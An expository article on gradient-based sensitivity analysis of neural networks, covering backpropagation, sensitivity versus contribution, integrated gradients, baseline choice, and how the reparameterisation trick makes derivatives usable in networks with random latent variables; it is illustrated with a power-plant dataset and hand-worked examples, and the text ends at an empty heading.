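# Gradient-based sensitivity analysis of deep networks, with and without random latent variables

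## Neural networks, latent variables and the question of which inputs matter

Gradient-based sensitivity analysis explains a trained neural network by differentiating its output with respect to each input and ranking the inputs by the size of the derivative. The output responds most strongly to the inputs ranked highest. These methods require the least computation of any way of scoring inputs. They were also the first that researchers applied to deep networks, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026).

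Some networks, such as variational autoencoders, contain a random quantity, so the same input can lead to different outputs. The derivative is then usually random too, and the analyst has to decide how to handle this randomness before ranking the inputs.

### A network as a function

A convenient example is a combined cycle power plant, which burns gas in one turbine and uses the waste heat to raise steam for another. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Combined Cycle Power Plant* (2014) is a public dataset of 9,568 hourly records from one such plant, which ran at full load between 2006 and 2011. Each record gives the air temperature, atmospheric pressure, relative humidity, "exhaust vacuum" (the pressure of the steam leaving its turbine) and the electrical power the plant delivered. *Prediction of full load electrical power output*, the study behind the dataset, explains that operators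 want to predict this power because it helps them earn the most from the available megawatt hours.

The temperatures range from about 2 to 37 °C, the air pressures from 993 to 1,033 millibars and the power output from 420 to 496 megawatts, according to *Real-time Electrical Power Prediction in a Combined Cycle Power Plant* (2019). Output falls on hot days because warm air is less dense.

A neural network for this task is a function f that takes four numbers, the inputs x₁ to x₄, and returns one number, the output y. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, over many passes through the records, until the predicted power is close to the recorded power. After that the weights stay fixed, and the network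 is an ordinary mathematical function with a very long formula.

### Derivatives and backpropagation

The partial derivative of y with respect to x₁, written ∂y/∂x₁, is the rate at which the output changes when x₁ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. If x₁ is temperature and the derivative is −1.8 megawatts per degree, a tenth of a degree of warming lowers the predicted power by about 0.18 megawatts. The derivative may be different at another temperature, or at the same temperature and a different humidity.

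The obvious way to get these numbers is to change each input slightly in turn and rerun the network. That takes at least one extra run per input, so four weather readings need at least four extra runs, but an image with a million pixels needs at least a million. The size of the change is also hard to choose. Too large a change misses the local slope, while too small a change means subtracting two almost equal numbers, which makes the estimate mostly rounding error.

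The chain rule avoids both problems. If y depends on u, and u depends on x, then the derivative of y with respect to x is the derivative of y with respect to u times the derivative of u with respect to x. If x affects y through several routes, the derivative is the sum of the products for each route. A network is a long composition of simple steps with known derivatives, so the chain rule can be used to differentiate the whole network.

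Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, work through a function small enough to follow by hand:

y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5.

The forward pass computes and stores the intermediate values: ln 2 is 0.693, the product is 10 and sin 5 is −0.959, so y is 11.652. The backward pass starts at the output, where the derivative of y with respect to itself is 1, and works towards the inputs. The logarithm and the product are added in y, so the derivative of y with respect to each is 1. The sine is subtracted, so the derivative with respect to it is −1. x₁ affects y through the logarithm, whose slope at 2 is 1/2, and through the product, whose slope in x₁ is 5, so the derivative of y with respect to x₁ is 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. x₂ affects y through the product, whose slope in x₂ is 2, and through the sine, whose slope at 5 is cos 5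 = 0.284, so the derivative with respect to x₂ is 2 − 0.284 = 1.716. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 raises y by 0.055, which matches the derivative of 5.5.

One backward pass produced both derivatives, and one would also be enough for a million inputs. This method is called backpropagation, or more generally, reverse-mode automatic differentiation. The chain rule also works forwards from the inputs, but each forward pass gives the derivatives with respect to only one input.

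According to Baydin and colleagues, the reverse mode computes the full set of derivatives in less than six times the computation needed to evaluate the function, and typically two to three times. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the usual figure as four to five times. In Baydin and colleagues' benchmark on a formula from the physics of fluids with 50 input variables, the reverse mode took about twice as long as evaluating the formula, while nudging the inputs one by one took almost 29 times as long. The reverse mode needs extra memory, because the computer must keep the intermediate values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

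Training uses the same procedure, which is why every deep-learning library includes it. In training, the backward pass starts from the prediction error and computes derivatives with respect to the weights. For sensitivity analysis, the pass starts from the output itself and computes derivatives with respect to the inputs, while the weights stay fixed. A network with several outputs needs one backward pass for each. The resulting derivatives form the Jacobian, a table with a row for every output and a column for every input.

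### Latent variables and variational autoencoders

Everything so far assumes that the four readings determine the prediction. A real plant's power also depends on things the dataset has no column for, such as a dirty air filter or a worn blade. One way to allow for them is to add a latent variable, usually written z. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) defines latent variables as variables that are "part of the model, but which we don't observe", so they are missing from the data. Training determines what z encodes, which may not correspond to the filter or the blade and often has no simple physical name.

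*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, which handles z with two networks. The encoder takes the input x and returns two numbers for each latent variable, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. These define a normal distribution, from which the computer draws z at random. The decoder then computes the output from z. In the original design, that output is a reconstruction of x, hence "autoencoder". Strictly speaking, the decoder returns the parameters of a distribution over x, and people who want a single answer generally use its mean.

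Training adjusts the two networks together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the data, subject to a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution for z moves away from the prior. The prior is a distribution that the modeller fixes beforehand, commonly a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Noise in z generally makes reconstruction harder, so without the penalty training would tend to remove the randomness by shrinking σ towards zero.

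The same construction can be used for prediction, with one set of variables as the input and another as the output. For the power plant, the encoder would take the four readings and the decoder would return megawatts. Suppose, with invented figures, that for an hour at 20 °C the encoder returns μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, and the decoder computes 460 − 12z. A draw of z = 0.5 gives 454 megawatts. Another run on the same four readings might draw 0.7, which gives 451.6, or 0.3, which gives 456.4. The readings and the weights are the same each time, but the predictions scatter around 454 with a standard deviation of 2.4 megawatts because z is drawn at random.

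The slope can also vary between draws. A slightly warmer hour changes the mean, and possibly the standard deviation σ, that the encoder returns. The effect of a change in σ on the output depends on where in the distribution the draw fell. To differentiate through the draw, modellers rewrite z as a smooth function of the input and a separate noise variable. This is called the reparameterisation trick.

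### Three questions in one

Even without randomness, "which inputs matter?" can mean several things. For example, a network with no latent variable might predict 454 megawatts for an hour at 20 °C and 1,010 millibars, with derivatives of −1.8 megawatts per degree and +0.06 megawatts per millibar (these figures are again invented).

Those derivatives are sensitivities. They describe how the output would respond to a small change in one input.

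A contribution is the share of a prediction that one input accounts for, measured relative to a reference. If the reference is an hour at 10 °C with the other three readings unchanged, for which the network predicts 474 megawatts, temperature accounts for the whole difference of −20 megawatts. Pressure contributes nothing because it is the same in both hours, even though the output is sensitive to it. Multiplying the temperature sensitivity of −1.8 megawatts per degree by the ten-degree difference only approximates temperature's contribution, giving −18 megawatts instead of −20, because the slope changes between 10 and 20 °C.

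Sensitivity and contribution can rank inputs in opposite orders. An appendix to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) gives the example of sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point where both inputs are zero. The slope in x₁ is cos 0 = 1 and the slope in x₂ is −sin 0 = 0, so by sensitivity only x₁ matters. But the function's value there is 1, all of it from the cosine term, so by contribution only x₂ matters. The two quantities also have different units, with sensitivity measured in units of output per unit of input (here, megawatts per degree) and contribution in units of output (megawatts).

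Contributions also depend on the reference. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where both sensitivities are 1. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up the derivatives along a straight line from the reference to the input, gives each input a contribution of one half if the reference is (0, 0). If the reference is (1, 0), the contributions are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Both results are valid because they are relative to different references.

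Sensitivity and contribution scores can differ greatly on a trained network. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared them on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. They trained a small network to predict the state of the system a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit), and scored every input against every output at 500 states. The signed sensitivities were almost uncorrelated with the scores from the simplest contribution methods, which multiply each derivative by the value of its input or do something similar. The correlations were between −0.08 and 0.02, and rose to at most 0.35 when signs were ignored.

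Noise in the network's derivatives does not explain the gap between the two kinds of score. Higgs and colleagues recomputed both directly from the governing equations, without the network, and each result agreed with the network's score of the same kind. A system with three variables is much simpler than a weather model, but there is no obvious reason why a larger network would make the two kinds of score agree.

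Researchers also use the terms "saliency" and "attribution" inconsistently. Higgs and colleagues call the plain derivative "saliency". *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which deals with language models, calls the derivative "sensitivity" and reserves "saliency" for the effect of each input word on the prediction, which is a contribution. Some authors restrict "attribution" to contributions, while Sarpong and Commey also count plain derivatives among attribution methods. It is more convenient to use "attribution method" broadly, for any method that gives each input a score for one prediction, whether the score is a sensitivity or a contribution.

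An input's causal effect is the change in the real-world outcome that would result if somebody changed the quantity the input measures. An operator who considers chilling the air at the plant's intake wants to know how many megawatts the plant would gain, and the network's derivative with respect to temperature may not give the right answer. One reason is that the derivative holds humidity fixed, whereas cooling air without removing water raises its relative humidity. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an input may influence the output both directly and through its causal effect on another input. Gradient methods do not account for the indirect influence. Their scores are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and Sarpong and Commey find that authors rarely state those assumptions.

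The claim that an input does not matter is ambiguous in the same way. *Null importance* (2026) shows that its meaning depends on how relevance is defined. Suppose two thermometers side by side in a plant always give the same reading. A network retrained without one of them predicts as well as before, so judged by prediction error, either one is dispensable. Shapley values, which average an input's effect when it is added to each possible subset of the others, can still give both thermometers a share of the credit, because each is useful when the other is absent. The network's sensitivity to each thermometer depends on how training happened to divide the weight between them. One might have a large derivative and the other zero, or each might have half, and the predictions would be the same.

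## The derivative as a measure of an input's influence

The basic gradient score of an input xᵢ is the absolute value of its partial derivative, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, computed at the point (the full set of input values) whose prediction the analyst wants to explain. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes the top-ranked pixels as those that need the least change to affect the output most.

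Some analysts keep the sign of the derivative when they rank inputs, so the inputs that raise the output most come first and those that lower it most come last. This ranking is useful for seeing the direction of each effect but misleading as a measure of influence. In the power plant example, temperature (−1.8 megawatts per degree) would rank below pressure (+0.06 megawatts per millibar) and even below an input with no effect.

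Others square the derivative. Squaring keeps the order of the absolute scores but widens the gaps, so derivatives of 3 and −2.5 become scores of 9 and 6.25. This is useful because the squares add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is at that point. Each score is therefore one input's share of the steepness. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, stress that the scores divide up the steepness, not the output. For a network that detects cars, the scores indicate what would make an image more or less of a car, not what makes it a car. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) similarly notes that, for text, the sum of the squares has no direct relation to the amount of evidence for a category.

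A single input often consists of several numbers. A colour pixel has three, and a word usually enters a network as a long vector. The analyst has to combine the derivatives for these numbers into one score. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value among a pixel's three colour channels, while the text paper adds up the squares. The choice can change the ranking. A pixel with derivatives 3, 0 and 0 ranks above a pixel with derivatives 2, 2 and 2 if the score is the largest value, but below it if the score is the sum of squares, which is 9 for the first pixel and 12 for the second.

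### From small networks to image classifiers

Researchers ranked inputs by their derivatives long before deep learning. *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks* (Steppe, 1994), a dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, reviews several such measures under the name "feature saliency". Their main purpose was to find inputs to drop, because a network with irrelevant inputs and little training data tends to predict new cases badly. Dennis Ruck's measure summed the absolute derivatives of all outputs with respect to each input over many sampled points. Guo and Uhrig averaged absolute derivatives in a model of a nuclear power plant to find the variables with the strongest effect on its heat rate, a measure of efficiency. They then trained another network to predict the top-ranked variable from the rest, and ranked that network's inputs too.

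Some of this early work was about network design rather than ranking. Fu and Chen (1993), in *Sensitivity analysis for input vector in multilayer feedforward neural networks*, derived the Jacobian of a layered network as a measure of its sensitivity to small perturbations. They analysed how the weights, the activation functions and the number of layers affect a network's ability to generalise and to correct errors in its input.

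Simonyan and colleagues applied the derivative to large image classifiers. They trained a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, computed the derivative of the winning class's score with respect to every pixel in one backward pass, and displayed the absolute values as an image they called a saliency map. They also used the maps to locate objects. A colour segmentation program outlined each object, using the pixels with the highest values as examples of the object and pixels with low values as examples of the background. In a 2013 competition, this method had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but the winner had used the objects' locations in training, while Simonyan and colleagues had used only the class labels. The maps evidently carried some information about where the object was, although the segmentation program also contributed to the result.

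### A network worked by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how a ranking can change from point to point:

y = 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 0.5·max(0, x₂).

The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a very common nonlinear function in deep networks. Its slope is 1 when its argument is positive and 0 when its argument is negative, so a unit either passes a derivative on unchanged or sets it to zero.

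At (2, 1) both units are active, since x₁ − x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The output is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 3. The input x₂ affects the output through both units, so its derivative is −3 + 0.5 = −2.5. The gradient is (3, −2.5), so x₁ ranks first.

At (1, 2) the argument of the first unit is −1, so that unit is off. Only the term 0.5·x₂ remains, the output is 1, and the gradient is (0, 0.5). Now x₂ ranks first and x₁ has no effect at all. The inputs have four regions in total, each with its own constant gradient:

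| Region | ∂y/∂x₁ | ∂y/∂x₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ positive, x₁ above x₂, such as (2, 1) | 3 | −2.5 | x₁ |
| x₂ positive, x₁ below x₂, such as (1, 2) | 0 | 0.5 | x₂ |
| x₂ negative, x₁ above x₂ | 3 | −3 | tie |
| x₂ negative, x₁ below x₂ | 0 | 0 | neither |

Each ranking is correct in its own region, but the ranking at (2, 1) does not hold for the whole network. The gradient at (2, 1) also predicts the effect of changes from that point only up to the edge of the region. If x₂ rises from 1 to 2, the output falls from 3.5 to 1, as a slope of −2.5 predicts. If x₂ rises further to 3, the same slope predicts −1.5, but the output is 1.5 because the first unit has switched off and x₂ now raises the output.

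The derivative does not exist on the boundary, where x₁ equals x₂. Software still has to return a value there, and it usually treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as 0.

### Units and typical variation

A derivative has units, and the ranking of inputs depends on them. In the plant example, temperature at 1.8 megawatts per degree ranks far above pressure at 0.06 megawatts per millibar. If the operators had recorded pressure in bars, its derivative would be 60 megawatts per bar and pressure would rank far above temperature, even though the plant and the network's predictions would be the same.

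The usual remedy is to multiply the size of each derivative by the input's typical variation, most often its standard deviation sᵢ in the data. The scaled score, |∂f/∂xᵢ|·sᵢ, has the units of the output, so the choice between bars and millibars no longer matters. Suppose in the hand-worked network x₁ has a standard deviation of 0.1 and x₂ has a standard deviation of 1. At (2, 1) the scaled scores are 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for x₁ and 2.5 × 1 = 2.5 for x₂. The score for x₂ is about eight times as high, even though x₁ has the larger raw derivative.

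The raw and scaled rankings suit different purposes. An engineer worried about an error of 0.01 in both readings should use the raw derivatives, because an error of that size changes the output more when it is in x₁. The scaled scores are better for finding which input's ordinary variation changes the output more. They also depend on the data used to compute the standard deviations. In records from the summer months only, temperature would vary less, so its scaled score would be lower even if the derivative were the same.

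Many analysts scale their inputs without thinking of it as part of the explanation. Steppe describes two common ways of preparing data for a network. One shifts and stretches every input to the same range, such as 0 to 1, and the other gives every input mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to an input prepared the second way is already the raw derivative times the raw input's standard deviation, so an analyst who multiplies by that standard deviation again has scaled twice. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), who describe a software package for sensitivity analysis in *NeuralSens*, warn that derivatives can mislead if the user has not normalised the inputs.

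### Which output to differentiate

A network that predicts megawatts has one obvious output to differentiate, but a classifier has several. Its last layer computes a score S_c for each class c, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities p_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ), which add up to 1. The analyst can differentiate the score, the probability, or the loss (the measure of error that training reduces).

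The derivative of the probability involves the scores of all the classes:

∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c · (∂S_c/∂xᵢ − Σₖ pₖ ∂Sₖ/∂xᵢ).

The bracket compares the effect of xᵢ on the score of class c with its average effect on all the scores, weighted by the class probabilities. For example, suppose two classes, A and B, each have probability 0.5. The score of A has derivatives 4 and 1 with respect to inputs x₁ and x₂, and the score of B has derivatives 4 and −1. Measured by the score of A, x₁ has four times as much influence as x₂. But increasing x₁ raises both scores equally, so it has no effect on the probability of A, while the derivative of that probability with respect to x₂ is 0.5. The brightness of a photograph could be an input like x₁, if a brighter picture raises every class's score equally.

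Simonyan and colleagues used the class score rather than its probability. When discussing a related technique, which generates an image that a network assigns strongly to one class, they explained that a program can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. A user who wants to explain a decision may still want that comparison with other classes. Grad-CAM is a method that uses derivatives at a late layer of an image network to make a coarse heatmap. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows that the Grad-CAM heatmap for a class's probability is a weighted sum of differences between that class's score heatmap and those of the other classes. The subtraction can remove regions of the image that belong to another class.

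Scores are also partly arbitrary. Adding the same quantity to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but if that quantity depends on the input, it changes the derivatives of the scores. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier by adding a quantity that depends strongly on one corner of a late layer. The probabilities and the heatmaps based on them stay the same, but the heatmaps based on scores are badly distorted.

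The derivatives of the probabilities almost vanish when the network is confident. If class A in the two-class example has a probability of 0.999, the derivative with respect to x₂ drops from 0.5 to about 0.002. The inputs keep the same order of influence at that point, but methods that rely on the size of the derivatives may work less well. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, but for this reason it suggests scores for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. It also mentions the logarithm of the probability as a third option.

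The derivative of the log probability is the bracket in the formula above without the factor p_c. That factor is the same for every input, so the probability and its logarithm rank the inputs at any one point identically by absolute derivative. The usual classification loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, also gives this ranking if the correct class is the one being explained. If the network is wrong, the loss ranks the inputs by their effect on a class that the network did not choose. For a regression network with squared error, the derivative of the loss is the derivative of the output times twice the error, so the loss and the output rank the inputs identically unless the error is zero, which makes every score from the loss zero.

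For a ranking at one point, the choice is therefore between the class score and the quantities computed after the softmax, and experiments have not settled which is better. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods of the Grad-CAM family tended to do better on probabilities and methods that integrate gradients did better on scores, the reverse of the 2023 advice. Results for plain gradients fluctuated. The arbitrary quantity in the scores is a good reason to prefer probabilities or their logarithms when the question is why the network chose one class over the others. A saliency map is hard to interpret if its maker does not say which output it refers to.

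### Gradient times input

So far every score has been a sensitivity. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an investment example to show how a contribution can differ from a sensitivity. A person's capital in ten years is 1.05 times the amount in one investment plus 10 times the amount in another. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. Ancona and colleagues argue that the two kinds of score serve different purposes and that people usually want an explanation to give contributions.

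The investment calculation multiplied each slope by the value of its input. Applying this method to a network is called gradient times input, and it defines the contribution of xᵢ as xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In the hand-worked network at (2, 1), x₁ contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and x₂ contributes 1 × (−2.5) = −2.5. These sum to 3.5, which equals the output. At (1, 2), the contributions are 0 and 1, and the output is 1.

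The sums are exact because multiplying both inputs of this network by any positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor. Montavon and colleagues show that gradient times input, summed over the inputs, equals the output for every ReLU network with this property, which includes all those without biases (constants that a unit adds to its weighted sum). Most real networks have biases, and for them the sum generally differs from the output.

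Gradient times input partly solves the problem of units. If pressure is in bars instead of millibars, the derivative is a thousand times larger and the reading a thousand times smaller, so the product is unchanged. But the product still depends on the scale's zero point. For an hour at 20 °C and a slope of −1.8 megawatts per degree, temperature's contribution is −36 megawatts. In kelvins, the same temperature is 293 and the slope is the same, so the contribution is about −528 megawatts, which is larger in magnitude than the plant's entire output. The method measures every contribution from zero, which for most physical quantities is either an arbitrary point on the scale or an unrealistic value.

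Some methods that look quite different are closely related. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the units of the previous layer, then repeats this layer by layer back to the inputs. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of it is equivalent to gradient times input if all the nonlinear functions are ReLUs. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a review of these methods, lists gradient times input among the explanations that come directly from the plain gradient.

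### Saturation and integrated gradients

Both the gradient and gradient times input can be zero for an input that plainly made a difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The output is 0 at x = 0, rises with a slope of 1 until x = 1, and then stays at 1. Researchers call this flattening saturation. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

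It also happens in trained networks. According to Steppe, Klimasauskas studied a small classification problem in which the derivatives differed significantly from zero only near the border between classes. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) follows the output of Inception V4, a large image classifier, as a black image gradually turns into a photograph. The output for the correct class rises early and then quickly levels off, so the gradient at the finished photograph reveals little about the rise.

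Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with this. The analyst picks a reference point x′, which they call the baseline, and draws a straight line from x′ to the point x. The contribution of each input is the average of its derivative along that line, times the distance that the input travels:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x. In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average derivative is ½ and the distance is 2, so the contribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output.

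The contributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The output's derivative along the line is the sum of each input's partial derivative times that input's rate of change, and integrating this sum from start to finish gives the total change in the output. Gradient times input is not guaranteed to add up to this difference when the slope varies along the line.

For the hand-worked network at (2, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient is (3, −2.5) everywhere on the line, so integrated gradients again gives 6 and −2.5. If the baseline is (1, 2) instead, x₁ is below x₂ for the first half of the line and above it for the second. The derivative with respect to x₁ is therefore 0 and then 3, with an average of 1.5, and since x₁ rises by 1, it contributes 1.5. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 0.5 and then −2.5, with an average of −1, and since x₂ falls by 1, it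 contributes (−1) × (−1) = 1. The contributions sum to 2.5, the difference between the outputs of 3.5 and 1. The contribution of x₂ is thus negative when measured from (0, 0) but positive when measured from (1, 2), because lowering x₂ from 2 to 1 helped to raise the output.

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, each of which needs a backward pass. Using too few points gives wrong contributions. With five points in the last example, three lie in the region where x₁ is above x₂, and the contributions come out as 1.8 and 1.3. By completeness, they should add up to the true change of 2.5, but they add up to 3.1. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum this way. They found that 20 to 300 points usually bring it within 5% of the true change, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

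The method has helped find faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, such as a protein. The method assigned identical contributions to several atoms in the same molecule, even though they had different neighbours. This happened because a flaw in the network's design kept information about atoms and about pairs of atoms from mixing fully.

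### Is a gradient of zero a mistake?

Sundararajan and colleagues treat saturation as a defect of plain gradients. They propose an axiom that requires an input to receive a nonzero score if a point and its baseline differ only in that input and have different predictions. They call this axiom "Sensitivity", which is confusing because plain gradients, which are sensitivities in the ordinary sense, violate it.

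The objection applies only when the derivative is used as a measure of contribution. In the saturation example, moving x from 2 to 1.9 or 2.1 leaves the output at 1, so a derivative of zero correctly describes the effect of a small change. Integrated gradients cannot measure that effect, and its score of 1 could lead an operator to expect that lowering x a little will lower the output. Ancona and colleagues distinguish between the two purposes, which supports this reply, even though they prefer contributions for explanations.

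A zero derivative at one point does not justify dropping an input from the model, because larger changes to that input may still affect the output. In this example, reducing the input from 2 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. Ranking inputs by the absolute value of their derivatives is also fragile in a saturated network, since the order depends on tiny remaining slopes. For a confident classifier, it may be more useful to consider changes of a realistic size than infinitely small ones.

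An input's contribution can differ from the effect of removing that input. In the hand-worked network with a baseline of zero, x₁ contributes 6 at (2, 1), but setting x₁ to 0 and leaving x₂ at 1 lowers the output by only 3, from 3.5 to 0.5. Because the inputs interact, no single number per input can describe the effect of removing each possible group of inputs. Ancona and colleagues prove that the main gradient-based methods, including gradient times input and integrated gradients, predict all of these effects only if the network behaves as a linear function.

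It is also debatable how strongly theory favours integrated gradients. Any path from the baseline to the input gives contributions that sum to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but they acknowledge that averaging over several paths can meet the same requirements. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while averaging over the two possible orders of raising the inputs gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective. Later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides four new sets of axioms, each of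 which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods, but users who don't find those axioms compelling can still choose another method.

### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output close to zero, such as a black image. A near-zero output alone is not enough, because an almost invisible change to a picture can reduce a class's score to zero. If that picture were the baseline, the contributions would partly reflect the change. For text, they use a vector of zeros for each word, which they found works well even though no real word has that vector.

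Zero is a poor default for many other kinds of data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* considers a medical network with blood sugar among its inputs. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so it is a poor way to represent missing information. A patient whose reading was zero would also get a contribution of zero for blood sugar, because the input would equal its baseline. Similarly, in images with a black baseline, black pixels always get a contribution of zero, even if they make up the object that the network recognised.

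The article compares several alternatives for images, and each has a drawback:

- The valid image furthest from the original gives every pixel some distance to travel. But it contains a lot of information about the original, so it does not represent absence.
- A blurred copy is a natural picture of missing detail. It favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, since smooth areas hardly change when blurred.
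- Random noise has no preferred colour. By chance some of its pixels will be close to the original ones and receive too little credit, so the analyst has to average the contributions over many random baselines.

Averaging over baselines requires choosing a distribution instead of a single point. One option is to draw baselines from the training data, which Sarpong and Commey list among the common choices, along with zero, the average of the data and blurred images. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that authors should state the ones they made.

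A baseline is easier to choose for tables of physical measurements than for images. For a power plant, an average hour or an hour at the plant's design conditions is sensible. The contributions then explain why the power in the hour being studied differs from the power in the baseline hour. An air pressure of 0 millibars would be a poor baseline because it makes no sense for a power plant and is far from every training record, so the network's output there would be meaningless. A plain sensitivity needs no baseline, which is one reason to prefer it when small changes are the concern.

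### What the software computes

In a deep-learning library, computing the gradient takes one call, gradient times input takes one more multiplication, and integrated gradients takes a loop. The user still has to choose the output, the units, how to treat the sign, and the baseline, so two programs that both report "importance" may be measuring quite different things. The names are little help because researchers use many of them interchangeably. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, lists six such terms, including "sensitivity" and "contribution".

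Pizarroso and colleagues describe NeuralSens, a free package for the statistical language R that accepts ordinary layered networks from several other R packages. For each row of a dataset, it multiplies the weights and the slopes of the activation functions layer by layer to get the Jacobian at that row. It summarises each input's derivatives over the rows by their mean, their standard deviation and the square root of their mean square. With only the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the hand-worked network would have mean derivatives of 1.5 and −1, and root mean squares of about 2.12 and 1.80. These are sensitivities in the sense used here, although Pizarroso and colleagues also speak of the "contribution" of each input. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) adds curves that show how the derivatives are spread over the data, since an average can hide an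 input that matters a lot in a few rows.

Users should not rely on Pizarroso and colleagues' claim that a network that predicts precisely enough will have the same derivatives regardless of how it was built and trained. The two thermometers that always agree are a counterexample. Even with a single input, close predictions do not guarantee close slopes. Adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a function never changes its value by more than 0.01, but it can change its slope by as much as 10.

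Some recent work measures an input's influence without derivatives. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) nudged one pixel at a time and measured the change in the overall size of the output from each block of layers in VGG-16, an image classifier. The sensitivity maps for red, green and blue differed considerably in the first block but looked much alike by the fourth. Miao and Matveev read this as a shift from colour to shape and texture, but concede that the maps support few firm conclusions. They refer readers who want partial derivatives to NeuralSens.

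## How a random latent variable changes the derivative

If a network simply draws its latent variable z at random, its output has no derivative with respect to an input that affects the output through z.

### Why a random draw has no derivative

A derivative is the limit of the change in the output divided by the change in the input, as the change in the input shrinks to zero. In the earlier power plant example, with μ = 0.5, σ = 0.2 and a decoder that computes 460 − 12z, the predictions at 20 °C have a standard deviation of 2.4 megawatts. If each extra degree raises μ by 0.15, it lowers the prediction by 1.8 megawatts on average.

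When an analyst raises the input air temperature by 0.1 degrees and reruns the network, the effect to detect is a drop of 0.18 megawatts. But the second run draws a new z, which alone makes the two outputs differ by an amount with a standard deviation of about 3.4 megawatts. Dividing by 0.1 turns this into an error of about 34 megawatts per degree, and a change of 0.01 degrees makes the error ten times larger. The derivative does not exist because the ratio of output change to temperature change does not converge as the temperature change shrinks.

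Backpropagation fails at the sampling step because the chain rule requires the derivative of every step, and drawing a number from a normal distribution has no derivative. Software that treats the sampled value z as a constant returns a derivative of zero for every input that affects the output only through z.

The reparameterisation trick changes the order of the steps. The computer first draws a noise variable ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which has nothing to do with the input. It then computes

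z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε.

This z has the same distribution as before, but once ε has a value, every step from x to y is differentiable. Kingma and Welling describe this as "externalizing" the randomness, because ε now enters the network from outside. The backward pass can then reach x through μ and σ.

In the plant example, ε = 1 gives z = 0.7 and a prediction of 451.6 megawatts. Suppose each degree of warming also raises σ by 0.05. Warming the air by 0.1 degrees while holding ε at 1 gives μ = 0.515, σ = 0.205, z = 0.72 and a prediction of 451.36 megawatts. The drop of 0.24 megawatts corresponds to a slope of −2.4 megawatts per degree, and a smaller change in temperature gives the same slope.

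### From training to explanation

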